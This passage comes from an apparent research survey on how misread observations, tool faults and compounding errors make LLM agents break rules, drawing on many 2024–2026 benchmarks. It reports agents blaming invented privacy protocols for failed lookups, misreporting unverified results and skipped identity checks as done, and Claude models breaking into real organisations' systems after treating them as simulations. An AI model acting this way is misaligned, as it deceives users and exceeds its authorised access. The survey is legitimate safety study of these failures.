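Faults that return an explicit error can also be harmful. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025 and including OpenAI's o4-mini. The first tool call always returned an error, after which the model could make a correct call. On average, accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points. Typing errors and rewording in the requests or tool descriptions reduced accuracy by less than five points. Larger models weren't reliably better at recovering. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 38 points,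 while the smaller Qwen3-8B's fell by 29.

Zhou and colleagues examined 808 failures by one small model. After the error, the model made a wrong tool call in 53% of cases and gave up and replied in text in 47%. The benchmark measures the accuracy of tool calls, so it counts both as failures, but giving up could be the right choice under a rule about access. For example, if a tool refuses the refund agent access to a customer's record, the agent complies with the rule by stopping and reporting the problem.

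The largest loss, roughly 40 points, came from misleading information about the tools themselves. Models often chose a tool whose name suggested it was cheap or fast, even when its description listed a higher cost. They received no error message, so this resembles a silent failure that occurs before the agent calls any tool.

### False safety refusals

An agent that receives no usable data may also give a false reason for not answering. Singh's *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) reports tests of four 2024 models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B) with 12 simulated business tools. Every tool call returned a success code, but the data were empty, null, malformed or cut short. Singh classified the agents' explanations to users, so the study measured the honesty of their replies, not task failure or rule-breaking.

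With neutral instructions, the agents acknowledged a technical problem in 43.2% of 396 usable runs and presented the faulty data as a real result in 56.6%. In one run (0.25%), the agent wrongly presented the failure as a restriction on what it was allowed to do. Singh then added a standard instruction to prioritise privacy and data security and not to share restricted information. With that instruction, these false safety refusals rose to 15 of 380 runs (3.95%, 95% confidence interval 2.2% to 6.4%). Nine of the 15 involved medical records. When one user asked for a patient's allergies, the agent blamed "privacy and security protocols", although no such protocol existed and the real cause was a failed lookup.

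The experiment has no condition in which the tools worked. Some agents might have refused to share medical records under the new instruction even with complete data, so the failed lookups may not have caused all 15 refusals.

The 56.6% figure also depends on a strict definition of fabrication. Singh counts "no transactions found" as a fabrication if the tool returned an empty list, but a working tool also returns an empty list for a customer with no transactions, so the agent can't tell from the reply alone whether the tool failed. Kaynar and colleagues, who could compare answers with known facts, found fabrication in 19.8% of runs with empty results.

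False refusals are rare in these results, but they can distort a compliance rate. A refusal on privacy grounds looks like rule-following, so someone who reviews only the final replies would count the run as compliant and might never learn that the database was broken.

### Results on newer models

Kaynar and colleagues provide the best comparison across model generations, because they tested models from 2024, 2025 and 2026 on the same faults. The newer models recovered far more often, but they didn't always fabricate less. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave almost twice as many correct answers as Llama-3.1-70B but fabricated answers at about the same rate. DeepSeek-V4 had by far the lowest overall fabrication rate, at 5.5%, but its rate was 27.2% with partial data.

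None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so those models' error rates on the same tests are unknown. More capable models will probably misread fewer screens and recover from more error messages. Missing data are harder to detect, because a list with half its rows removed can look exactly like a complete short list. Even a perfect reader would need other information to detect the fault, such as the expected number of rows.

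## How one error makes later errors more likely

The series model gives every step the same chance of error, whatever happened before. In language-model agents, one error often raises the chance of another. The agent can keep a false statement in its context and reuse it, a wrong action can take it into a situation it handles less well, and a record of earlier mistakes can itself make the model less accurate.

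Suppose an agent misreads 1% of its observations until its first misreading and 10% after that, and each misreading has a 5% chance of breaking a rule. The table compares the true compliance rate over 100 steps with three estimates that assume a constant rate:

| Misreading rate | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| 1%, then 10% after the first misreading (true rate) | 82% |
| Constant 1%, measured on steps with no earlier error | 95% |
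| Constant 1.4%, the average over 10-step runs | 93% |
| Constant 4.3%, the average over 100-step runs | 81% |

The average over full-length runs gives nearly the right answer. Short test runs don't, because most of them end before the first misreading.

### A false fact that stays in use

Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Waiting would have been reasonable if Alex had received the question, but the agent never checked whether that had happened.

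In 74 of the 95 failed runs studied, the agents kept and reused a mistaken plan or belief. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on the contradiction in only seven. In 41 runs no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. One agent noted that its distances to several gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

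Because all of these runs failed, they can't show how often a false fact leads to a failure. Gurram (2026) estimated this with an experiment in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*. Seven models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, did the same tasks with and without a planted error, using simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. To plant the error, the software intercepted the agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with a valid but wrong value, such as Manchester instead of London. The agent then received the reply to the altered call. A program compared each run's calls and answers with the correct ones.

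| | Pairs of runs | Wrong without the planted error | Wrong with it | Increase (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,085 | 52.4% | 74.5% | 22.0 points (18.4 to 25.5) |
| Pairs in which the altered run made at least one call and every call was valid | 376 | 26.3% | 71.0% | 44.7 points (38.4 to 51.0) |

Of the 516 tasks that the agents got right without the planted error, 286 (55%) went wrong with it, as did 186 of 277 (67%) in the second group. That group is less suitable for a causal estimate because Gurram selected it by what happened after the error. Some of the differences between runs are also due to chance, since 47 tasks went wrong only in the run without the planted error.

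In 157 of the 286 runs that went wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the right value. Its own request had been correct, so it could discover the problem only from the reply. The increase was between 25 and 36 points for five of the models but close to zero for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash. Those two rarely completed a valid tool call in this test, so a wrong argument had little chance to affect them. Many calls were invalid because the test software didn't show the models which arguments each tool expected, so the percentages could be quite different in other systems.

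The measured increase also depended on the scoring method. When three language models judged the same pairs by comparing the answers with short task descriptions, the increase appeared to be only 2.5 points. An earlier version of the paper reported a propagation probability of about 0.62, but Gurram has withdrawn that figure because the scoring method behind it didn't measure propagation.

### Actions that lead to unfamiliar situations

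An agent's mistakes can also change the situations it has to handle. For example, the agent that had opened 19 data windows by step 40 faced a screen that a competent user would rarely produce. If its training contained few such screens, it would probably make more errors there.

The best-known mathematical result on this problem comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's actions. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the cost of errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose the policy departs from the expert's choice with probability ε at each step, measured in situations that the expert gets into, and that a wrong step costs 1. Over T steps, there are T chances to make a first mistake. In the worst case, the policy gets every later step wrong too, so each first mistake costs at most T. The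 expected cost is therefore at most

ε × T × T = εT²

If ε is 0.1%, independent errors would cause an average of 0.1 wrong steps in a 100-step run and 0.2 in a 200-step run. If the policy never recovers from its first mistake, the averages are about 4.9 and 18.8, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps.

This growth happens only when mistakes lead to situations that the policy handles badly and can't easily recover from. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011), Ross, Gordon and Bagnell describe a way to reduce the problem. They let the policy act, ask the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, and add the answers to the training data. If the policy learns well from this data and each mistake adds at most a fixed loss u over the rest of the run, the total loss grows only in proportion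 to uεT. The taxiing aircraft has a low u because it can usually steer back after a wrong turn.

Only the number of wrong steps can grow with the square of the run's length. In the 100-step example, at most εT, or 10%, of runs contain any mistake, but those runs average about 51 wrong steps. So if the expert always complies, the agent complies in at least 90% of runs, even if it never recovers from a mistake. The later wrong steps matter most for rules that the first mistake usually doesn't break, because each one is another chance to break such a rule.

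### A history of mistakes

In 2025, Sinha and colleagues tested whether past mistakes make a model less accurate even when the task gets no harder. They isolated execution, the ability to carry out a plan the model has already been given. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no other knowledge or planning.

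Of the first seven models Sinha and colleagues tested, all but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. The models were less accurate on later turns. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline wasn't just old mistakes being counted again.

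The decline could have come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories in which a chosen share of the answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100:

- **Length:** With a completely correct history, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect.
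- **Mistakes:** The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models became. This also happened to the very large models.
- **Reasoning:** Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer stayed about equally accurate, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues call the effect of past mistakes "self-conditioning". They suggest it arises because language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one. The reasoning models may avoid it because their training rewards correct results, or because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the text. Asking other models to write out their steps did not remove the effect.

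Two other remedies had mixed results. Asking models to recheck their totals helped one model family at first, but the checks soon used up the available text length. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, but it suits only tasks where older information doesn't matter. A refund agent that can no longer see whether it verified the customer could easily break a rule.

Reasoning also increased how many numbers a model could add in a single turn. Even very large models couldn't reliably add more than six without it, while GPT-5 could add 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432 with reasoning, both with at least 80% accuracy. These scores are from 2025, and newer models can probably do considerably more.

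Later evidence suggests that reasoning doesn't solve the problem of false facts. In Gurram's experiment, the planted error raised the failure rate of o3-mini, a reasoning model, by 34 points, though in only 35 pairs of runs. The two results are compatible because a model can add each new number correctly and still report the wrong total for the rest of the run.

There is also some evidence of self-conditioning outside the addition task. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three sets of more realistic tasks and judged that between 20% and 48% of them, depending on the set, resembled self-conditioning. For example, a shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. Chen and colleagues cite a study of coding agents in which runs showed measurable signs of trouble before they visibly failed, which suggests that errors depend on what came before. None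 of the 2026 studies discussed here repeated the test with planted histories, so they don't show how strong the effect is in current models.

### Where errors enter long runs

In the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the original error came a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the final failure came a median of 67% of the run later. A language model located the errors, but for 88 runs a human had also labeled the decisive mistake. The two locations were within one step of each other in 52 of those runs. In 37, the language model placed the error at an earlier step than the human did, usually because the plan already contained the wrong assumption before an agent acted on it.

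Some of these failures may have had little to do with the early error. In more than half of one system's 29 runs, a content filter stopped the agents, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by five models. Once an agent made a mistake, the labellers also marked every later step that depended on it as wrong, until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to something unrelated. The shares in the table therefore reflect how long errors lasted as well as how often they began:

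| Type of task | Wrong steps in failed runs | Wrong steps in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions (HotpotQA) | 64.6% | 14.0% |
| Web research (GAIA) | 62.6% | 12.4% |
| Using software tools (BFCL) | 31.9% | 3.8% |
| Customer service (τ²-Bench) | 48.0% | 8.0% |

In question answering and web research, the first error often came at the first step, for example as an invalid tool call. In customer service it tended to come later, often because the agent broke a rule or misunderstood a new request. A test that covers only the start of a conversation would miss many of these violations.

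Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks by adding subtasks. They collected more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. As tasks got longer, success usually declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply. A constant error rate per step would instead produce the largest percentage-point drop at the beginning. However, each added subtask could require several actions and make the task harder in other ways, so the pattern doesn't prove that the error rate per step rises.

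Planning errors were common in these runs and often came early, so they affected many later actions. In longer tasks, agents also ignored instructions that were still in their context. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells a database agent never to touch the payments schema, and the agent later proposes deleting an index from it. This tendency to ignore instructions increases w, the probability of a violation that no misreading caused, later in a run.

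### Recovery

The same data from Fan and colleagues show that agents can succeed despite some errors. Successful customer-service runs averaged 12.6 steps, and 8% of the steps were wrong, so a typical successful run contained about one wrong step. Either the agent corrected the mistake or the mistake didn't affect the result.

Recovery has to remove the cause of the error. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that when agents did respond to a problem, they typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the problem returned. The researchers also judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs, and that in 56 others the same plan, task description or stopping rule would have led to the error again.

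### Half-lives and time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that this horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard rate could explain METR's results. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. If H is the 50% time horizon, the probability of completing a task of length t is

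2^(−t/H)

The horizon is then a half-life, so an agent with a one-hour horizon completes half of all one-hour tasks and a quarter of all two-hour tasks. One possible reason, from Forethought's edition of the essay, is that a task is a series of steps and failing at any of them can end the attempt.

Ord changed this view in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepts a new analysis of METR's data that uses a more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution:

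probability of success = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale, and the hazard rate is constant if k is 1, rises if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. For humans, k was about 0.37. Newer models had longer horizons because λ had improved, while k had changed little.

The choice of formula matters most when an agent has to be highly reliable. Suppose that a model has a 50% horizon of 27 hours. The two formulas then give these task lengths:

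| Required success rate | Constant hazard rate | Falling hazard rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

These figures are extrapolations, not measurements. METR's 2025 paper found that 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, a ratio between those in the two columns. The 99% horizons are extremely uncertain because, as Ord notes, METR's formula fits the data slightly better than the Weibull distribution and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long.

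The 50% horizons are uncertain too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, note that models' capabilities are getting harder to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible systematic errors in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more certain than the horizons.

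A falling hazard rate can be consistent with Sinha and colleagues' finding that models made more errors as a run went on, because METR's data mainly compare tasks of different lengths, not early and late steps of the same run. Suppose that an agent has a 10% chance of failing per hour on half of its tasks and a 1% chance on the other half. The average hazard rate is 5.5% in the first hour but only 2.2% after 20 hours, because most of the remaining runs are on the easier tasks, even though the agent hasn't become more reliable during any run. The hazard rate could even rise within each run and still fall on average.

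*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes that a task's length measures its difficulty, much as a chess rating measures a player's strength. An agent's chance of success depends on how its ability compares with that difficulty. This model fits METR's data about as well as a constant hazard rate does, so the data may not reflect a series of steps, and a good fit can't show how often an agent errs at each step.

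On some long tasks, agents either do well or fail badly instead of declining steadily. In Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business, Chen and colleagues report that capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered. Wang, Wen and colleagues list misread delivery schedules among the causes. The breakdowns had no clear connection with how full the model's context was. Chen and colleagues conclude that treating errors as independent is a useful starting assumption but not an established law.

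### Why longer time horizons don't show higher compliance

An agent with a longer time horizon can complete longer tasks, but those tasks also give it more opportunities to break a rule. Suppose an agent has a 0.5% chance of a first violation in each hour of human working time. It complies in 99.5% of one-hour tasks but only 87% of 27-hour tasks. To comply in 99.5% of the 27-hour tasks, it would need to cut its hourly violation rate by a factor of about 27.

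Time horizons also measure task success, not compliance. An agent that reverses an improper refund can still complete the task, but it has already broken the rule. Better recovery can therefore lengthen an agent's time horizon without raising its compliance rate.

METR measures time horizons largely on software tasks whose results a computer can check. Agents often get clear feedback on these tasks, such as when a program doesn't run. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November 2026 update found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker on tasks that require judgment than on coding. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. An agent that receives an outdated customer record may get no feedback,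 so its ability to fix a failing program is weak evidence that it would notice the error.

Newer models may still comply more often, as Rabanser and colleagues found in their airline tests. This is more direct evidence than a time horizon because they checked each run for violations instead of inferring compliance from success.

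## How a false belief becomes a broken rule

A false belief leads to a violation when it makes a forbidden act seem permitted or a required act seem unnecessary. The refund agent, for example, breaks the rule against improper payments if it mistakes an ineligible customer for an eligible one, but not if it makes the opposite mistake. Therefore, the probability c that a misreading leads to a forbidden act depends on what the agent gets wrong and in which direction.

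### Four kinds of false belief

An agent can hold a false belief about a fact of the case, as when the refund agent misreads the risk level and pays an ineligible customer. The false belief can also come from the customer. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes customer-service agents that act on a customer's unverified claim.

An agent can be wrong about which steps it has completed. For example, it calls the identity tool, the call times out, and a later summary of the conversation wrongly lists the customer as verified. The agent then pays without the required check, which breaks the rule even if the customer is eligible and is who they claim to be. The opposite mistake, thinking a completed step still needs to be done, is harmless unless repeating the step breaks a rule, as a second payment would.

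An agent can be wrong about which rule is in force. The shop has shortened its refund period from 60 days to 30, but the search tool returns the old version. The agent reads the order date correctly and pays a refund on day 45. This is a perception error, not a misunderstanding of the current rule, because which version is in force is a fact about the world. The outdated rule can affect every run in which the tool returns it.

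The agent may be wrong about its situation as a whole. If it believes it is working in a test copy of the shop, where no real money moves, it may pay a refund that it knows would be improper in the real shop. It has read the customer's record correctly and knows the rule, so correcting its understanding of either would not help. This kind of false belief can affect every action in a run.

An agent can also form a false belief because it never receives a relevant fact. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, tested five models on office tasks where this can happen. In one, a user asks the agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the folder's three files is restricted to managers and human resources staff, but nothing the agent can see indicates this. The models broke the rule in 54 to 59 of the 60 cases with a hidden restriction (90%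 to 98%). They also made errors in 2 to 8 of 60 similar cases where the request was allowed.

These results come unusually close to measuring c, because the agents had no way to know about the restriction and nothing blocked their acts. They apply to acts a user directly requested, and the instructions encouraged the agents to carry out requests. Since the tools hid the restriction in every case, the results don't show how many violations the agents would have avoided if they had seen it.

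### Skipped lookups in MANTRA

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, built 285 tasks from written manuals in six domains, including retail and airline customer service. GPT-5.4 turned the manuals into checks on an agent's tool calls and separately wrote a formal description of each procedure. A solver then searched for sequences of calls on which the two disagreed, so that the researchers could repair or remove faulty checks. Six models, most of them small, attempted each task five times. None reached very high compliance, and together they failed nearly 10,900 checks:

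| What went wrong | Failed checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never made a required call | 6,349 | 58% |
| The agent never made the call that an ordering rule refers to | 2,006 | 18% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 2,184 | 20% |
| The agent made the right calls in the wrong order | 250 | 2% |
| The agent met none of the options in an either-or check | 105 | 1% |

Agents left out a call, usually a lookup, much more often than they made the right calls in the wrong order, which was rare. For example, they failed 615 checks in the retail tasks by not fetching an item's details.

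Skipped lookups also led to forbidden actions. In the office-procurement tasks, agents failed 178 checks by creating purchase orders and 96 by booking travel. The manual requires agents to look up the inventory before creating a purchase order and the travel rules before booking. An agent that orders a monitor without looking up the inventory is acting as if none were in stock, even though it has not observed this.

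In one retail task, a customer wants to swap an item in an order that can no longer be changed. Qwen3.6-36B made six lookups and left the order alone in all five attempts. Two smaller models looked up the order once and then immediately tried to change it, also in all five attempts. This shortcut failed several checks at once, so the shares in the table don't represent separate mistakes. The list of calls doesn't show whether the smaller models missed the order's status, misunderstood the rule or disregarded it.

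Anand and colleagues also measured how often agents made a change before looking anything up. For the five models with published figures, the rate was between 0% and 8% in retail but between 35% and 66% in airline cabin safety. This measure misses many skipped lookups because it doesn't count an agent that makes one lookup but skips another it needed. Gemma4-8B's rate in retail was 0%, for example, although it was one of the two models that failed the item swap, where it made one lookup before the change.

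### Successful runs that break procedure

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses a language model to check recorded runs against them. The researchers applied it to 424 runs from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, achieved a perfect result in 58 runs, but it violated procedure at least once in 48 of them (83%).

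Many of the violations were minor. The most common was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the model did in 128 of its 140 runs. Others were more serious. OpenAI's o4-mini skipped a required identity check seven times before changing a customer's account.

In one successful run, a customer with seven flight reservations asked the agent to cancel two that clashed with others. The agent cancelled the right two and reported success, but it didn't fetch the reservations again to confirm the change. If a cancellation had failed silently, the agent would have wrongly believed that it had worked. However, the confirmation step came from a plan that AgentPex had generated for the task, so skipping it didn't necessarily break a rule that the agent had received.

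### Compliance as completion

*StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) defines compliance as the probability that an agent completes every required transition in a run. A transition is a move from one stage of the task to the next, and a test at the end of each stage determines whether the agent has completed it. For the refund agent, the required transitions could be verifying the customer, finding the order, confirming eligibility and paying the refund.

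If the transitions are independent, the series model applies. For m transitions, the most reliable of which the agent completes with probability q,

compliance rate ≤ q^m

Huang and colleagues argue that q falls as the agent's context gets longer, because the agent becomes less likely to act on any single instruction. They assume this in their model and did not measure it.

The definition works for rules that impose duties, which account for most of the failures in MANTRA. It doesn't cover prohibitions, so an agent that completes all four transitions and then pays a second refund still counts as fully compliant. An agent that confirms eligibility from an outdated record also counts as fully compliant, unless the test at the end of that stage also checks the record's date.

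StateGate also keeps two records of progress, one written by the agent and one maintained by separate software. A difference between them can reveal a false belief about progress, but only if the software checks for the right evidence. In a software audit, one rival system in the study produced 25,232 files for review but analysed only 19 of them. A test that only counted files would have marked the stage complete. The study covers a single audit task, so it can't show how often this happens.

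### Labels and causes

None of these benchmarks establishes why an agent broke a rule. Many studies try to find the cause by having a person or a language model read the finished transcript and label the error, but the labels can overlap. *FAMA* (2026), for example, has one category for violations, such as proceeding when the required conditions aren't met, and another for misread tool output, such as overlooking data that would change the action. A refund agent that misreads the risk level and issues the refund fits both categories.

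Cao and colleagues used more specific comparisons. Their language-model judge checked the agent's statements against the tool results, its actions against the rules, and its claims about what it had done against its actual tool calls. The first comparison can reveal a misreading that the agent repeats to the customer, but not a tool fault, because the agent's statement then matches the false result.

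Even a correct label shows only that an error and a violation occurred in the same run. An agent that misread the risk level might have paid the refund even if it had read the level correctly. Language models are also poor at finding the decisive step in a transcript. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, cites a best accuracy of about 14% on Who&When, a benchmark for this task.

### The counterfactual test

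A better method is to replay the run with the true observation and see whether the violation disappears:

1. Restore the run to the point at which the agent received the false observation.
2. Replace that observation with the true one and leave everything else unchanged.
3. Let the same agent continue, and record whether it breaks the rule.
4. Repeat this many times, and do the same with the original observation.

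The fourth step is necessary because a language model can act differently each time. The effect of the error is then

effect = Pr(violation with the original observation) − Pr(violation with the true observation)

Suppose the refund agent pays in nine out of ten replays when the record falsely shows "normal" and in one out of ten when it correctly shows "critical". The false reading then raises the probability of a violation by 80 percentage points. If the agent instead pays in eight out of ten replays with the true record, the effect is only 10 points, and most of the risk is counted in w, the probability of a violation with another cause.

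If the agent misread a correct observation, the test needs a change, because replacing the screenshot with the same screenshot does nothing. The researcher can instead add an explicit statement, such as "the risk level is critical". But any added statement might make the agent more careful, so a fair comparison would add an equally prominent but irrelevant statement to the original run.

Dividing responsibility among several errors in one run is also difficult. Suppose a customer's record has two entries that each rule out a refund, and the agent misses both. Correcting either error prevents the payment, so each seems fully responsible and the two effects add up to 200%. Shah's method uses the Shapley value, which averages the effect of correcting each error over every possible order of correction. Here, the first correction has the full effect and the second adds nothing, so each error is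 assigned 50% on average.

A researcher who corrects one error at a time can also miss a cause. If the agent misreads the risk level and has also retrieved an old rule that allows refunds to high-risk customers, it may issue the refund even after the researcher corrects one of these errors. The researcher would have to correct both to see their effect.

### How close existing studies come

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) used two language models to classify the methods of 41 studies of agent failures. One model identified a single study that restored a working intermediate state and continued the same agent from there, and the other identified three. The study of more than 3,100 long runs by Wang, Bai and colleagues is among those that only label transcripts.

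Shah's software comes closest in principle, because it can replace an observation and let the agent continue. Shah validated the method only on small artificial models with known causes. There, it divided responsibility for a joint failure almost equally, at 0.44 and 0.45.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) replayed runs of agents handling refunds, recalls and damaged stock in a simulated shop's back office. The tasks include traps such as an outdated rule stored beside the current one. A second model reads a failed run and chooses one action to replace. The software restores the exact state before that action, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue five times. It also replays the original action five times, to account for failures that the agent would have avoided on a second try.

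In 62 failed runs, the replacement actions chosen by the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points more than replaying the original action did. In five of the runs, no model found a repair. A replacement can be a lookup that gives the agent a fact it had missed, so some repairs probably do correct a false belief. But the study changes actions instead of observations and measures task success instead of compliance. It also includes only tasks that an agent failed repeatedly, so it leaves out occasional misreadings.

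*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a weaker standard. It holds a step responsible if at least one replacement for that step turns the failure into a success, which could happen by luck. When it can't run the later steps, it predicts them. Gurram's experiment, described earlier, planted an error in a run instead of fixing one. It measured wrong calls and answers, not broken rules.

A replay is informative only if it restores the original conditions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, then restored each one several times. The restored copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time, because the saved states didn't include the position of the random-number generator. The restored copies always agreed with each other, so comparing only them would have missed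 the problem. Once the researchers saved the generator's position too, all 24 states matched the original run.

The researcher also has to restore the world to its state before the error took effect. If they correct the record after the refund agent has paid, the agent knows that the customer is ineligible but the refund has already gone out, a situation that could never have occurred.

### Real systems mistaken for simulations

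Tests of Claude models in 2026 provide a serious example of a false belief about a whole situation. The models had to break into simulated computer systems to find a hidden piece of information. In July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic reported three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Its September assessment added a fourth and examined the first three in detail. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it.

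Anthropic's July report treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation. The September assessment concluded that the models had also discounted evidence that it was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the model's statements.

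It considered the case of Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying. Researchers showed each tool result on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's written reasoning clearly treated only three results, about 1%, as such signs. The model could therefore recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently during the task.

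The researchers then approximated the counterfactual test by restoring the transcript to an earlier point, changing the evidence and letting the model continue. At one such point, when the signs of a real system were made stronger, the model said its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45%. When a tool result included an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet, the model never took the original harmful step, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to continue.

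Both the false premise and the model's handling of evidence therefore contributed to the violation. An unambiguous correction stopped the original act, but weaker evidence changed what the model said and not what it did, so better observations alone might not have prevented it.

Another model, used only for internal research, did stop after it recognised a real company's name, but this was partly luck. When the researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when the company name was fictitious, and it always stopped when they started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real.

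Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but falsely believed that the exercise allowed the attack, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. The instructions hadn't specified which systems were in scope, and the model attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Even a correct reminder of the rule can become less effective within a few turns. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier.

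Differences between conditions in these replays are more reliable than the absolute rates, because the transcripts still contained the model's earlier actions, another model simulated some of the tool results, and language models graded the outcomes. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

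### Compliance through incapacity

An agent can also comply because it is unable to perform the forbidden act. Potham (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Adherence to Hierarchical Safety Principles*, tested six models in a small grid world where they had to reach a goal. One rule prohibited picking up a blue key, and another prohibited stepping on red tiles. The table shows how often two of the models followed each rule, based on 40 runs per entry:

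| Model | Never pick up the blue key | Never step on red tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 95% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 75% |

Potham found that Scout generally failed to pick up objects at all, which makes it seem much more obedient in the first column. Maverick could pick them up, so it broke the rule more often. On the red tiles, where breaking the rule took only an ordinary move, Maverick complied more often than Scout.

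Access to tools can have a similar effect. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two older open models the same rules on bank transfers with and without a payment tool. The models couldn't make a forbidden transfer without the tool, but with it they attempted or completed one in up to 85% of runs, depending on the model and the type of request. In one group of scenarios, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs when the software blocked such transfers, and completed one in 41% when the software allowed them. A compliance rate that counts only completed violations would leave out the blocked attempts.

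Better perception could therefore increase violations. Suppose the refund agent tries to make a forbidden refund in 10% of runs for reasons unrelated to misreading, but finds the refund button only half the time. These attempts cause violations in 5% of runs. If misread customer records cause violations in another 4%, the compliance rate is 91%. Now suppose better screen reading lets the agent find the button 95% of the time and reduces the violations from misread records to 1%. The attempts now cause violations in 9.5% of runs, and the compliance rate falls to 89.5%.

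The numbers in this example are invented, and none of these studies measured how better perception affects violations. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models broke fewer airline rules, so greater ability doesn't have to reduce compliance. Engineers can check for incapacity by testing the same act when it is permitted, as Potham did by running every scenario with and without the rule. If an agent rarely manages the act even when allowed, a high compliance rate is weak evidence that it would follow the rule once it became capable of the act.

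## Estimating violation risk from recorded agent runs

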